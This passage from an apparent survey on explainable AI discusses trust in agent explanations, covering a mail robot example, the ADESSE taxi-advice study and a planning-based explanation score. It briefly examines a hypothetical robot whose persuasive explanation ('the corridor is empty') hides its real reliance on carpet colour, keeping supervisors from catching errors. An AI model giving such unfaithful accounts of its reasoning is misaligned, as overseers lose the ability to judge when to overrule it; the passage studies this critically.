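In the building where the robot usually chooses well, the persuasive explanation improves the result, although it prevents the person from catching any errors. Someone who tested it only there would judge it a success on both trust and performance. In a building where the blue carpets are in the wrong corridors, the persuasive explanation gives worse results than no explanation. In both buildings, people accept the robot's choices less often with the informative explanation than with the persuasive one, and they get better results.

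Researchers can test whether people trust a good agent more than a bad one. Anderson and colleagues describe a driving study by Huang and co-workers in which participants saw how two agents behaved in critical situations. Participants placed more trust in the agent that had trained for longer. This is better evidence than higher average trust, because that agent deserved more trust. But people also need to know when a good agent is making one of its rare mistakes.

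### Do people decide better with the advice?

Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, in *ADESSE* (2024), measured joint performance with an agent that advises taxi drivers. One network predicts how many passengers will ask for a ride in each square of a city grid. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses these predictions to recommend where to drive. The explanation has three parts:

- a list of the inputs that most affected the forecast for a chosen square, such as the time or the weather;
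- a heat map that compares the predicted demand with the number of available taxis;
- an arrow in every square showing what the agent would recommend there, darker where the choice matters more.

Drivers can understand the forecast that the first network passes to the second. A driver who knows that a concert has been cancelled could see that the map still predicts a crowd at the venue, and ignore the advice. The arrows show what the second network recommends but don't explain why.

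In the experiment, 28 people played a taxi game for 12 steps with these explanations and for 12 steps with a set of five saliency maps. With the new explanations, they were more satisfied on all seven questions and took about 27% less time to choose. Their average reward was 98.2 with the new explanations and 90.2 with the saliency maps. The difference in reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the abstract presents it as an improvement.

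Nobody played without explanations, so the experiment shows only that people liked these explanations more than a bulky alternative and read them faster. Schleibaum and colleagues also recorded how often people followed the advice, but they don't report the result in their discussion of the experiment. That result would matter here because a higher reward could come from accepting more of the advice or from rejecting the bad parts of it.

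### Scoring an explanation by the plans it leads to

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an explanation by how well its recipient can plan with it. The paper tests this idea on directions for finding treasure in a maze, where the writer sees the whole map and the reader sees only the nearby squares.

To score a set of directions, a language model first turns the text into preferences for certain actions and a map of how valuable each location is, much like the two outputs of AlphaZero's network. A simulated agent then uses this guidance to look for the treasure, and asks for a new translation if it gets stuck. The score is

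U = −α · (average number of requests for guidance) − β · (length of the shortest successful path) + γ · (share of attempts that succeed),

where α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

Fifty people wrote 1,200 sets of directions for 24 maps. The researchers used the scores to select a good, a medium and a bad set for each map. Another 50 people rated the selected directions, and their ratings followed the same order. The 150 people who were given directions took paths that were about 8 steps shorter on average than those of the 50 people who had none. Moving from bad to medium directions, or from medium to good, saved roughly another 4 steps.

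The simulated reader was not a perfect substitute for people. It often failed with 15 sets of directions that people rated highly. These tended to be long, with many turns and exact step counts. It did well with 19 others that people found less helpful. These were usually short and mentioned landmarks.

These were directions that people wrote for other people, not an agent's reasons for its choices. Even if the score were adapted to a hybrid agent, it would not measure whether an explanation was faithful. In the mail robot's original building, "Go north, the corridor is empty" would lead to a good plan, even though the network had responded to the carpet. "My estimate depends mostly on the blue carpet" would help less there, but in a building with different carpets, the supervisor could use it to decide when to overrule the robot. A score based on planning would therefore reward the true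 reason only if the test included situations in which the network was wrong.
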